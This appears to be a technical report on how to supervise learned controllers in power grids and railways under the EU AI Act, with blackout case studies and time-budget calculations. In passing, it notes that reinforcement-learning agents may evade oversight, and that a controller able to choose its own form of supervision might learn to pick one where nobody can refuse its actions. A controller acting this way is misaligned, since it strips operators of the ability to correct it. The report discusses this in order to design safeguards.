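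In Article 14(3), the phrase "when technically feasible" applies only to oversight measures that the provider builds into the system. The article also provides for measures that the provider identifies beforehand and the deployer carries out, such as having a second operator on duty during storms. A provider that can't build in a safeguard therefore still has to look for one that the control room can apply.

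The loosest limit is in Article 14(4), where all five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Wojdyło, writing for In Principle, takes "proportionate" to set how intensive the oversight must be, so people might check a low-risk system only at intervals but watch a highly autonomous one constantly. On the same reading, "appropriate" means that the measures must fit the kind of system. Wojdyło warns against using the word as an excuse for dropping a measure, and accepts that some systems will have to run less efficiently so that people can properly oversee them.

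An instant stop is a sound default, but in a grid, halting abruptly in the middle of a switching sequence can be more dangerous than letting the controller finish. A provider could reasonably argue that an instant stop is inappropriate there. The provider would still have to give the operator another way to intervene, since point (e) offers that alternative. For example, the controller could complete the step it has begun and then hand over control.

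Article 14 does not specify how quickly a supervisor must be able to respond, how many controllers one person may oversee, whether anyone has to watch continuously, or how often overrides must succeed. If operators catch nine out of ten wrong switching commands in time, an assessor cannot determine from the article whether this oversight is "effective". Article 15 requires the provider to declare accuracy figures for the AI system, and Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include them, but neither requires a success rate for overrides.

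### What the provider supplies and what the deployer does

Recital 73 calls, where appropriate, for operational constraints that the system itself cannot override and for a system that responds to its human operator. It also calls for mechanisms that inform people whether, when and how to intervene. Recitals are not legally binding, but this one is valuable for learned controllers because it describes safeguards that a policy's training cannot supply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the evasion of oversight as a risk that reinforcement learning creates for AI agents. In a grid controller, the constraints would include the line limits and the list of substations the controller may operate. Both belong in separate software that the policy cannot alter, and the stop command should not have to pass through the policy.

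Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known limitations and foreseeable risks. Under Article 13(3)(d), they must also describe the human oversight measures, including the technical means of interpreting outputs. For a topology controller, good instructions would name the grid model and the operating conditions used in training. They would also state how long a takeover takes (the transfer of control from the controller to a person or a simpler program) and which actions cannot be undone. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, notes that the provider's technical documentation must also contain an assessment of the oversight measures. An assessor can therefore ask both whether the measures exist and why the provider chose them.

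Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to its instructions and, under Article 26(2), to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority is the easiest of these to neglect. A grid operator who must first telephone a manager, perhaps one who answers for the cost of running power stations differently, lacks the authority to switch off the controller. Similarly, a railway dispatcher needs to be able to reject the software's train order without having to justify each minute of delay afterwards.

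Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A grid company can suspend the controller only if it can run the grid without it, which becomes less certain each year the control room depends on the controller.

The Act requires providers to make oversight possible and deployers to assign it to competent people, but no sentence plainly requires deployers to oversee. In Principle rejects a possible argument that Article 26(2) governs only who does the overseeing, if anyone does. Wojdyło reasons that the instructions must contain the oversight measures and the deployer must follow the instructions, so the deployer must carry out the measures. This is convincing as far as it goes. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their resources when carrying out the measures, but does not allow them to skip any. However,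 Wojdyło's argument makes the deployer's duty depend on the quality of the provider's instructions.

#### The grid company that builds its own controller

A grid company that is both provider and deployer must prepare the technical documentation, choose the oversight measures and write the instructions that its own operators must follow. It remains the provider even if a consultancy or university wrote the software, because the definition also covers anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name. For systems in electricity supply, Article 43 lets the provider assess conformity internally, so no outside body has to examine the system before it is put into service.

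When one company buys a controller from another, the buyer asks what it cannot do, and a supplier who conceals the answer risks a dispute. This check may be weaker when the same company develops and operates the controller, because the development team and the control room may share a director and a deadline. The Act doesn't require them to be separate, but a sensible company would still have the control room formally accept or refuse the controller, based on written instructions tested by someone outside the development team. Market surveillance authorities can intervene later and can ultimately order a non-compliant system off the market, but by then it would already be operating the network.

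### Standards that should fill the gaps

European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the EU has published the reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025.

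Human oversight has also moved from Part 1 of the standard, prEN 18229-1, to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. Part 1 still covered logging, transparency and human oversight in the January 2026 working documents that Nannini and colleagues used, and older guidance, including VDE's, still refers to it. The draft of Part 1 that went out for comment in May 2026, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Serbia's standards institute still described Part 3 as covering transparency and human oversight when it registered the project in March (ISS, 2026), but by August the title no longer mentioned transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the Part 3 draft, came out on 7 August and was open for comment until 7 October.

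The draft's table of contents, which DIN has published, lists clauses on several questions that Article 14 leaves open. These include the "reaction timeframe", cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, overload, tests for automation bias, and the transition to a safe state. Disregard, override and reverse each have their own clause, which fits the view that they are different functions. The draft also divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. According to BSI's summary of the scope, the draft isn't specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to give grid companies a number of seconds for a topology action.

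The final version of Part 3 could come quickly. In October 2025, the European standards bodies decided on a temporary fast track for delayed AI standards, which skips the formal vote if the result of the comment stage is positive. CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained that comments on such a draft would then be held for the next version. The decision was made before Part 3 became a separate document, so the fast track may not apply to it. If it does, a grid operator's objection to the clause on infeasible intervention might not lead to any change until the second edition.

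In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how people can observe a system's state, how control passes between system and operator, what the transfer requires, how to handle uncertainty during it, and how to verify all this. These are the right subjects for a company designing how operators take over control. But TS 8200 is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. The same would be true of ISO/IEC 42105, general guidance on human oversight that was open for comment until February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

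The European Commission has not yet filled the gap either, but it promised in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) to issue separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers.

### The Spanish regulator's recommendations

For now, one of the more practical documents is a guide to Article 14 that Spain's AI supervisory agency developed with companies in a pilot scheme (AESIA, 2025). It is not binding, and the agency planned to update it after the Omnibus. Its two running examples are a smart insulin pump and a system that awards social aid.

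AESIA's most original recommendation is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to see whether staff notice. In the insulin example, the software proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must recognise the error and enter the right one. AESIA wants this mode to work only in test environments, because a planted error in live operation could cause a real one. The mode would transfer easily to a grid simulator, where the controller might propose a topology action that breaks the N-1 rule. This goes well beyond the awareness mentioned in point (b), because it measures how many of the planted errors operators catch.

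The guide is less helpful on autonomy. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, and is wary of letting a system act first and a person correct it afterwards, because the harm may be hard to reverse. This suits an insulin dose that a doctor can review before the patient refills the pump, or a topology recommender if the operator has several minutes. It would effectively prohibit a voltage controller that must act within seconds, a case AESIA does not discuss. The guide acknowledges that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It adds that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the other checks must be, which is probably the better principle for grids.

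At every level of autonomy, AESIA calls for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately and a business continuity plan for the process it supports. In a control room, the plan matters more than the mechanism. AESIA also recommends recording both the system's action and the person's final one. The provider builds and documents the technical means, while the deployer decides how much autonomy to allow and documents the procedure for it. The deployer's choice is limited, because under Article 14(3) the provider should have identified the oversight measures before delivery. A grid company that lets a recommender act alone when the system's instructions foresee approval by a person departs from the provider's design.

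### Operating rules that already apply

Grids and railways already had operating rules before the AI Act. Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, the "system operation guideline", is binding on Europe's transmission operators. Each must determine in real time whether its system is in a normal, alert, emergency, blackout or restoration state. It must also prepare and activate remedial actions, which can include topology changes, when the grid exceeds its security limits or would exceed them after a single failure. When choosing an action, the operator must consider how long it takes to activate and what could go wrong, including faults that the switching itself might cause. If the action affects a neighbouring grid, the two operators must coordinate.

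The regulation doesn't specify whether a person or a program issues the switching command, and the transmission company is responsible for the result either way. The company must also train and certify the employees who run the grid in real time, and uncertified employees may not work unsupervised in the control room. A company that includes its learned controller in this training meets part of the requirement in Article 26(2) of the AI Act.

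The regulation suspends the N-1 rule during switching sequences and while the operator prepares and activates a remedy. If an operator uses the stop button to halt a learned controller halfway through a sequence, the grid could be left in breach of the rule unless someone promptly completes the sequence, undoes it or finds another remedy. Local distribution companies are mostly outside these operating rules, so there may be less existing law to build on for a controller in a town's network.

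Railways have a more developed system for judging changes. The rail safety directive, Directive (EU) 2016/798, makes train companies and infrastructure managers responsible for the safe operation of their part of the railway. Each must run a safety management system that includes arrangements for staff competence and a commitment to apply knowledge of human factors. Like the interoperability directive, the rail safety directive does not cover metros and trams.

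Regulation (EU) No 402/2013, the common safety method for risk assessment, explains what a company must do before it changes something. If the change affects safety, the company decides whether it is significant, using expert judgement and six criteria:

- the credible worst outcome of a failure, allowing for safety barriers outside the system
- how novel the change is
- how complex it is
- whether the company would be unable to monitor it and intervene throughout its life
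- whether the company would be unable to go back to the old system
- how it adds up with other recent changes

A significant change requires a full risk assessment, which an independent body then examines. The company can show that a risk is acceptable by applying recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly.

A learned rescheduling tool would score high on novelty, but the interlocking would remain a separate barrier, and dispatchers could return to working by hand if they kept in practice. The company might reasonably decide that the change is not significant, but it would have to document why. A learned driving controller with no driver in the cab would be a significant change by almost any assessment, and almost no similar systems exist to compare it with.

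The common safety method covers monitoring, intervention and reversibility, much as Article 14 does, but it applies them to the whole change over its whole life, so reversibility means restoring the old system rather than undoing one decision. It also sets a numerical limit on failures, which the AI Act does not. Where the failure of a technical function could lead directly to a catastrophic accident with many deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further if it shows that such failures happen no more than once in a billion operating hours (about 114,000 years of continuous running). No one could demonstrate this for a human with a stop button, so a railway that relies on a supervisor to catch a learned controller's dangerous errors will have trouble making its safety case. The usual solution is a separate technical barrier, such as train protection.

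The sector rules for grids and railways primarily address the company that runs the grid or the trains, whereas Article 14 primarily addresses the system's designer. A grid company needs to satisfy both the grid rules and Article 14. In rail, the operating company has the main responsibility for now, and its contract with the supplier is the obvious way to secure the information that Article 13 would otherwise guarantee.

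### What an assessor could check

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the assessor's choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which are expensive and have to cover the different contexts in which people oversee AI. A reasonable compromise is to review documents for the duties that concern documents and watch people work for the rest. The grid checks below follow from provisions that will bind directly. The rail checks apply the same ideas to a controller that drives trains, and a company could use them in its safety assessment now.

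| Provision | Check on a grid controller | Check on a train-driving controller | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1), effective oversight in use | Watch a night shift: can the operator see the controller's status and act on it alongside other work? | Can the driver or remote operator do so at full speed and in poor visibility? | Provider and deployer |
| Article 14(2), risks and misuse | Match every risk in the risk file, including use during excluded outages, to an oversight measure or a reason for having none | The same, including use on a line the controller was not trained for | Provider |
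| Article 14(3), type of measure | Find the dated document that lists which measures are built in and which the control room must apply | The same for the vehicle and the operating company | Provider |
| Article 14(4)(a), understanding and monitoring | Show operators recorded grid states: can they pick out those beyond the controller's tested range? | Can staff name the weather, track and signalling conditions that it cannot handle? | Provider and deployer |
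| Article 14(4)(b), automation bias | Plant errors in a simulator and count how many operators catch | Plant a wrong speed or stopping point in a driving simulator | Provider and deployer |
| Article 14(4)(c), interpretation | Ask what a proposed action will do to the most loaded line and which steps should follow | Ask why the train is braking and where it will stop | Provider |
| Article 14(4)(d), override and reversal | Replace an action and see whether the controller repeats it; ask for the list of actions that nobody can undo | Replace a speed command and see whether the new one holds | Provider |
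| Article 14(4)(e), safe halt | Stop the controller after each step of a switching sequence in a simulator and check the grid's limits, including N-1 | Stop it at a platform, on a bridge and in a tunnel | Provider and deployer |
| Recital 73, built-in constraints | Try to exceed a limit through the policy's own commands, and to stop the controller while the policy's software hangs | Try to exceed the permitted speed in the same way | Provider |
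| Article 13, instructions for use | Compare the stated training conditions, limits and takeover time with the version now running | The same, after every software update | Provider |
| Article 26(1) and (2), use and staffing | Compare the rota with training records, and find the written authority to switch off without permission | The same for drivers, remote operators and dispatchers | Deployer |

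## Choosing a form of supervision from the time available

Article 14 sets no response time, so a company has to work one out from the physical system. That time largely determines which form of supervision can work. In approval mode, the controller acts only after a person confirms the action. In veto mode, it acts unless a person stops it. In bounded autonomy, it acts alone within limits that people set beforehand. An operator with half an hour can use any of these, but one with ten seconds has too little time to assess an action before approving it.

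### Calculating the time budget

The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of a problem and the last moment at which intervention still prevents harm. Because a remedy takes time to work, that moment comes before the harm does:

$$B = T_{\text{harm}} - T_{\text{actuate}}$$

Here B is the time budget, T_harm is the time from the first sign to the harm, and T_actuate is the time the remedy needs to take effect. The end of the budget is the "last time to decide" that Mussi and colleagues describe. Before then, the supervisor has to detect the problem, diagnose it and decide what to do. Whatever remains is the margin M:

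$$M = B - (T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{diagnose}} + T_{\text{decide}})$$

If M is negative, the supervisor cannot prevent the harm, however good the stop button is. Even a positive margin can be small. For example, a line will trip in ten minutes, and the switching needed to prevent it takes three. An operator who takes one minute to notice the alarm, three to find the cause and two to compare remedies has one minute to spare. A telephone call to a neighbouring control room could easily use up that minute.

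The company should measure these times with its own operators, on night shifts as well as in the training room, and plan for slow responses. A time allowance that only just covers the typical response will be too short about half the time.

The supervisor of a learned controller has to catch the controller's mistakes as well as faults in the grid. An overloaded line raises an alarm, but a bad switching operation may look like any other. An operation that breaks the N-1 rule may do no harm until a line fails, and by then there is no time left to intervene. A person or an automated system therefore has to check each operation against the rule before it is carried out.

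#### A braking train

For a train, the budget is easier to calculate from distances. A train that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops after v/a seconds and v²/2a metres. At 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second) and 0.7 m/s², stopping takes about 64 seconds and 1,410 metres. A reaction time of 5 seconds adds about 220 metres, for a total of roughly 1,630 metres.

It would be wrong to subtract the 64 seconds from the time the train would take to reach an obstacle at full speed. An obstacle 2,000 metres ahead is 45 seconds away, so the subtraction gives a negative budget, yet the train can stop in time because it slows down on the way. The correct budget is the spare distance divided by the speed:

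$$B = \frac{D - v^2/2a}{v}$$

When the distance to the obstacle, D, is 2,000 metres, the driver has 13 seconds to begin braking. At 1,500 metres, the driver has 2 seconds. At 1,000 metres, a collision is unavoidable, but intervening can still be worthwhile because braking sooner lowers the impact speed. A train that brakes at once hits the obstacle at about 86 km/h, and one that brakes after 5 seconds hits it at about 107 km/h.

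A driver or remote operator will often not see an obstacle 1.6 kilometres ahead, especially at night or on a curve. Fast trains therefore rely on signals and train protection, which a person supervising a learned driving controller cannot replace.

#### How fast grids and railways change

Events in a grid can take anything from a fraction of a second to several hours. Two official blackout investigations show how much time people had to act, although neither blackout involved a learned controller. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), published by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, explains how Italy lost its electricity supply. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the conclusions of a panel set up by ENTSO-E, UCTE's successor.

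| Process | Typical or recorded time | Can a person intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| A relay trips a faulty line | Often a fraction of a second | No |
| A relay trips a severely overloaded line | About 4 seconds (Switzerland, 2003) | No |
| Voltage at a 400 kV substation falls to 320 kV | About 7 seconds (Hungary, 2003) | No |
| Power stations trip one after another because of high voltage | 27 seconds from the first large trip to collapse (Spain, 2025) | Only through measures prepared beforehand |
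| Frequency collapses in a grid cut off from its neighbours | 2.5 minutes (Italy, 2003); about 3 seconds (Spain and Portugal, 2025) | Hardly |
| A train brakes from 160 km/h | About 64 seconds | Yes, if the hazard is visible early enough |
| A line at about 110% of its capacity overheats | 13 to 15 minutes (Switzerland, 2003) | Yes |
| A disruption requires trains to be rescheduled | Minutes in an emergency, otherwise up to a few hours | Yes |
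| A gas-fired power station starts up | 1.5 hours (Spain, 2025) | Yes, as a precaution |

The two frequency collapses differ so much because the Spanish grid had already lost many of its power stations when its lines to France disconnected. A company therefore can't design its supervision around a single time budget for frequency collapse.

### Italy, 28 September 2003

At 03:01, electricity arced from a 380-kilovolt line in the Swiss Alps to a tree, and the line tripped. Its flow shifted to neighbouring lines, and one of them, Sils–Soazza, was then carrying about 110% of its nominal capacity. UCTE later calculated that Sils–Soazza could carry this load for about 15 minutes before it sagged too far. At the highest current recorded, only 4% above the average, the limit would have been 13 minutes.

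The operators did not know about this limit. ETRANS, the Swiss coordination centre, had one operator on shift. Automatic attempts to reconnect the tripped line failed, as did a manual attempt at 03:08. At 03:11, ETRANS telephoned the control centre in Rome and asked it to reduce Italy's imports by 300 megawatts. Rome completed the reduction at 03:21. At 03:25, Sils–Soazza also arced to a tree and tripped. The remaining lines to Italy tripped within about 12 seconds, and the isolated Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes later.

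The overload was tolerable for 15 minutes and the reduction took 10, so ETRANS had about five minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and decide what to do. It needed to call Rome by about 03:07 but called four minutes too late.

However, calling for the same reduction earlier might not have saved the line. Sils–Soazza held for 24 minutes, longer than the calculated limit, so the reduction took effect before the line tripped, but it was too small. The 300-megawatt reduction only brought Italy's imports back to roughly the agreed level. According to UCTE, the appropriate remedy was to shut down the pumps at Italian storage power stations, which were using about 3,500 megawatts.

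Approval mode suits an emergency like this one. A good recommender could have displayed the deadline and calculated that 300 megawatts was not enough, and the operator would have had a few minutes to check its proposal. But the recommender would have needed live data from both countries' grids, and the two control centres began to extend their data exchange only after the blackout. Someone in Rome would also have had to act on the proposal. Once Sils–Soazza had tripped, no form of supervision that waits for a person could have kept Italy connected.

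### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout followed half an hour of unusual grid behaviour. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish transmission operator REE, describes voltages and power flows oscillating from 12:03. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and connecting more lines, but these measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push it up.

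From 12:22, REE's control room reconnected shunt reactors, which are large coils that lower the voltage. It had disconnected some of them a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. It also called for another gas-fired power station in the south to help control the voltage, but the one it chose needed an hour and a half to start.

The voltage began its final rise at about 12:32:00. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts near Badajoz followed at 12:33:16, and 928 more in several provinces a second or so later. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, the part of the alternating current that affects voltage without delivering energy, so each loss raised the voltage further and tripped more plants. At 12:33:19, the peninsula's grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Its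 alternating-current lines to France opened at 12:33:21, and it collapsed at 12:33:24.

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. ENTSO-E concludes that operators could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch the reactors by hand. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel proposes controlling them automatically. People would still choose the voltage at which a reactor switches on, but they would do so beforehand.

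REE puts more of the blame on power stations that absorbed too little reactive power or disconnected when they should not have. REE ran the grid, so it has an obvious interest in that explanation. The expert panel also found fault with the power stations. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the panel as led by experts from two unaffected operators. The panel did not identify a single cause, and manual switching is only one of the factors it lists.

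Automatic systems also failed to stop the collapse. The Spanish and Portuguese schemes that disconnect customers when the frequency falls worked as designed, but the underlying problem was high voltage, and REE explains that disconnecting customers raised the voltage further. A learned controller that reacts within seconds could fail in the same way if its training never included such a case.

The time available also depends on which warning sign it is counted from. People had less than half a minute after the Granada trip, and under a minute and a half after the final voltage rise began. The oscillations gave about thirty minutes' warning, which was enough to switch reactors but not to start a power station.

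ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's factual findings, mentions a generating unit in Andalusia that became unavailable the evening before the blackout. REE replaced it overnight, but decided in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. It is uncertain whether one more unit would have been enough, but the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. People had hours to decide on such reserves, far longer than the seconds available to make up for their absence.

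### Approval mode

Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, explain how to put a learned topology controller under a person's control. The controller, from the Viennese company enliteAI, had won RTE's 2022 competition acting by itself in simulation. In the approval workflow, it only makes proposals:

1. A monitoring program compares the live grid with its operating limits.
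2. When the program expects a line to exceed its limit, the controller searches for switching operations that would relieve it. The learned policy determines which possibilities it explores first.
3. The operator receives a ranked list. For each proposal, it gives the expected relief and the result of safety checks such as N-1.
4. The operator tries out proposals in a simulation of the grid.
5. The operator confirms one, the software carries it out, and monitoring resumes.

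According to Fuxjäger and colleagues, the time available for a remedy is several hours in planned operation and a few minutes after an equipment failure. The software produces its list in under three seconds, which leaves nearly all of that time for the operator.

The main advantage of approval mode is that a bad proposal has no effect unless a person accepts it. The operator can also use information that the controller lacks, such as a call from a crew working at the substation. Some of what operators know can be built into the software. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed topologies to operators and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. They then turned the answers into constraints for the software, which should leave operators with fewer unworkable proposals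 to reject.

The operator has to actually check the proposed switching plans. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested such plans under wind that differed from the forecast, for example 25% stronger in the east of the grid and 25% weaker in the west. Over 75% of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share did much worse than doing nothing, with potentially disastrous overloads. A ranked list based on one forecast doesn't show which plans would do badly if that forecast were wrong, so the operator needs either time to test them or software that has already tested them.

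Approval mode also fails when nobody answers. If a train dispatcher misses a proposal, trains keep to the existing plan and passengers may arrive late. Missing a proposal can be dangerous in a power grid, where an overloaded line continues to heat up until someone acts.

#### GridOptions

One way to give people more time is to ask them earlier. TenneT's GridOptions tool does this for the Dutch grid by recommending topology actions against congestion for later the same day or the next day (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). The tool finds these actions by optimisation rather than with a learned policy, but a learned recommender could fit into the same workflow.

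In early 2025, the tool covered only eight substations, and its long computing time restricted it to day-ahead use, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). Even simple topology changes could reduce congestion on lines by 10 to 20%. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, notes that such tools remain in "assistance mode", in which they provide context and recommendations. It adds that control-room operators who receive this advice already have to gather information from several separate systems.

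An operator who approves a plan the day before can compare alternatives and ask a colleague, but the plan rests on a forecast. A sensible procedure would therefore combine a thorough review the day before with a quick check of the actual line loadings just before switching.

#### How many proposals one person can check

Approval also takes up the supervisor's working time. If n proposals arrive each hour and each takes t minutes to check, the share of the supervisor's time they fill is:

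$$u = \frac{n \times t}{60}$$

Reviewing 20 proposals an hour at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, which leaves the operator 20 minutes for telephone calls, alarms, maintenance and all other control-room work.

Waiting makes this worse, because proposals do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly t minutes, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the supervisor can start on one:

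$$W = \frac{u \times t}{2(1-u)}$$

| Proposals per hour, at 2 minutes each | Share of time filled | Average wait before checking starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 0.5 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

At 20 proposals an hour, the average proposal takes four minutes from arrival to decision, which may be more than its time budget allows. At 27 an hour, it takes 11 minutes. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the supervisor does nothing else and that one problem does not cause another. In a storm, proposals come in clusters, when the supervisor also has other work.

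Sending operators fewer proposals, for example by combining the steps of a switching plan into one decision, is better than having them check faster. At 30 seconds each, 20 proposals take only 17% of the hour, but if a proper check takes two minutes, operators are approving proposals they haven't properly checked. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) warns that a constant stream of alerts and advice can overload operators, delay their responses and cause them to misread critical information. It recommends that software filter and prioritise what it displays.

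### Veto mode

Veto mode has two versions. In one, the controller announces an action and waits for a fixed time before carrying it out. In the other, it acts immediately, and the supervisor can interrupt or reverse the action. The waiting period gives the supervisor a chance to prevent mistakes but uses up part of the time budget.

The waiting period has to be long enough for the supervisor to understand the action but short enough to leave time for another remedy, because a veto does not relieve the overloaded line. For the line that trips in ten minutes, with a switching time of three, an operator who cancels at the end of a two-minute waiting period has eight minutes left. The alternative also needs three minutes to take effect, so the operator has five minutes to choose it. With a six-minute waiting period, the operator would have one. A good interface would display a prepared alternative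 next to the cancel button.

Veto mode lets routine actions go ahead while the operator is busy, and lets the operator concentrate on the doubtful ones. If the operator glances at each of 20 announced actions for 15 seconds and examines four of them for two minutes each, this takes 13 minutes an hour instead of the 40 needed to examine all 20. The saving depends on the operator recognising which four need examining, which is hard when a learned controller's good actions can look as strange as its mistakes.

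In veto mode, an operator who does not object may agree with the action, may be on the telephone, or may have stopped paying attention after hours of faultless operation. The log will look the same in each case. Veto mode is therefore a poor choice for irreversible actions, unless the waiting period is long and the operator has to acknowledge the announcement.

On trains, a veto can work within seconds. A driver supervising a learned controller can apply the emergency brake with one trained movement, without knowing why the controller failed to slow down. A grid operator has no equivalent action, because cancelling a switching operation doesn't fix the problem that prompted it.

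### Bounded autonomy

In bounded autonomy, people set limits on the controller before it acts. A grid company might let a learned controller operate switches at five named substations, only when the load on a line exceeds 95% of its limit, and no more than four times an hour. The controller needs no permission to act within these limits, and people review its record afterwards.

The Swiss transmission operator already uses an AI tool that works much like this. According to Swissgrid (2026), its Optimizer decides how much control energy the grid needs, which is reserve power that corrects imbalances between generation and consumption. It then selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, while operators keep an overview and regularly check the tool. This relieves them of routine work that involves many small decisions in quick succession.

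People can also influence a controller by setting its priorities. The enliteAI controller has a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly it favors topology actions over redispatch, which means paying power stations to change their output. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested it on simulated days with congestion. At 0.5, the controller used about 20% as much redispatch as a plan without topology actions and about 57% as much switching as a plan without redispatch. It also left less congestion than either plan. If the breakers are switching too often, an operator can turn the setting down once instead of repeatedly rejecting proposals.

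The highly automated railway rescheduling that Mussi and colleagues outline works similarly. The software detects disruptions, decides on changes and carries them out. Supervisors review its performance and adjust its rules, such as which trains take priority and how long a delay must be before the software intervenes.

Bounded autonomy is the only one of the three forms that can work when only a few seconds are available. It also lets people think through the limits before an alarm sounds, but they have to foresee what could go wrong. The Iberian load-shedding schemes, for example, stayed within their rules and still raised the voltage. A learned controller could also make a series of small changes, each within its limits, that together leave the grid in a state nobody intended. Limits on single actions do not prevent this, so the company also needs limits on the resulting state of the grid.

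#### Proposals for dividing the work

Sharma and Pursiainen use "bounded autonomy" more broadly, for arrangements in which people and machines share control of critical infrastructure. They distinguish four modes of oversight. In the first, software runs without a person, for tasks such as balancing loads within milliseconds. In the second, a person monitors steady operation and can step in, as in veto mode. In the third, a person must approve high-consequence decisions, including restoring service and reconfiguring a network. In the fourth, used in a crisis, people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI works within them.

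The proposal rests on a review of research and standards, with no trial in a control room. Its most useful idea is that a system can use several modes at once, one for each function. Assigning a mode to each type of task is less convincing, because the time available for the same task can vary. There may be a day to reconfigure a network or only three minutes, and the operator can properly approve the change only if there is enough time. In Italy in 2003, the task of relieving the Swiss lines stayed the same from 03:01 to 03:25, but the time available fell from minutes to seconds when the Sils–Soazza line tripped.

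The AI4REALNET project has three levels of human control: full human control with AI support, joint learning by humans and AI with adaptive autonomy, and full AI-based control that humans have certified as trustworthy. These correspond only roughly to the three forms of supervision. Full human control includes approval mode, and certified AI control is close to bounded autonomy. The middle level, which concerns how people and software learn from each other and share the work, could include a veto. Certification happens before operation, so it does not determine who may intervene once the system is running. Mussi and colleagues, who belong to the project, acknowledge that how far human oversight is feasible remains an open question.

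### Changing the form during operation

Adjustable autonomy means the form of supervision changes with the situation. This makes sense for a grid, where an operator might have four hours to deal with a line on a calm afternoon but only four minutes to deal with the same line after a fault. The software could estimate the time available for each action and request approval when the operator has more than ten minutes, announce the action and wait before taking it when there is less time, and act alone within narrow limits when there is almost none.

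This rule gives the controller more independence as the situation becomes more dangerous, and emergencies are often furthest from its training. It could therefore let the controller act alone when it is least reliable. The company can reduce this risk by permitting fewer actions whenever it gives the controller more independence. For example, the controller might be allowed to propose any topology when four hours are available, but only to choose among a few switching operations that engineers have tested for that fault when one minute is available.

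Changes of form can also confuse people. An operator who believes that the controller is waiting for approval may leave a proposal until after a telephone call, unaware that the software has started a countdown. The software should always show the current form and signal each change. It also needs a buffer around each threshold, or an estimate that varies between nine and eleven minutes will keep switching it back and forth. People should set the rules for these changes in advance, because a learned controller that could choose its own form of supervision might learn in training to choose one in which nobody can refuse its actions, if that earned more reward.

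A railway has less need for such changes because its tasks are already separate. A dispatcher can approve most rescheduling proposals, since there are usually minutes or hours to decide, but a supervisor of driving has only seconds and can only veto.

### Matching supervision to the time budget

The thresholds below are rules of thumb that no law prescribes, and a company should replace them with the times it has measured. Each time budget excludes the time the remedy needs to take effect. The company should move to a stricter form of supervision if an action is irreversible or the controller is new to the control room, which fits the proportionality requirement in Article 14(3). If there isn't enough time for the stricter form, the company should not let the controller take that action. If the workload is heavy, the company should cut the number of proposals before it relaxes supervision.

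| Time budget | Grid example | Railway example | Form of supervision | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | Power stations tripping on high voltage | Obstacle just beyond the braking distance | Separate automatic protection; bounded autonomy for the learned controller | Sets limits beforehand; a driver can still brake, but the safety case should not depend on it |
| 10 seconds to 2 minutes | Voltage rising quickly after a change in power flows | Obstacle visible well beyond the braking distance | Grid: bounded autonomy. Train: immediate veto by an attentive driver | Grid operator monitors and can switch to a prepared fallback; driver brakes |
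| 2 to 10 minutes | Overload after a line trips | Order of two trains approaching a junction | Veto mode with a waiting period for reversible actions; approval for the few that are irreversible | Checks the announced action and has an alternative ready |
| 10 minutes to 2 hours | Overload expected later in the shift | Rerouting around a broken-down train | Approval mode, if proposals fill less than about half of the person's time | Tests proposals in a simulation and confirms one |
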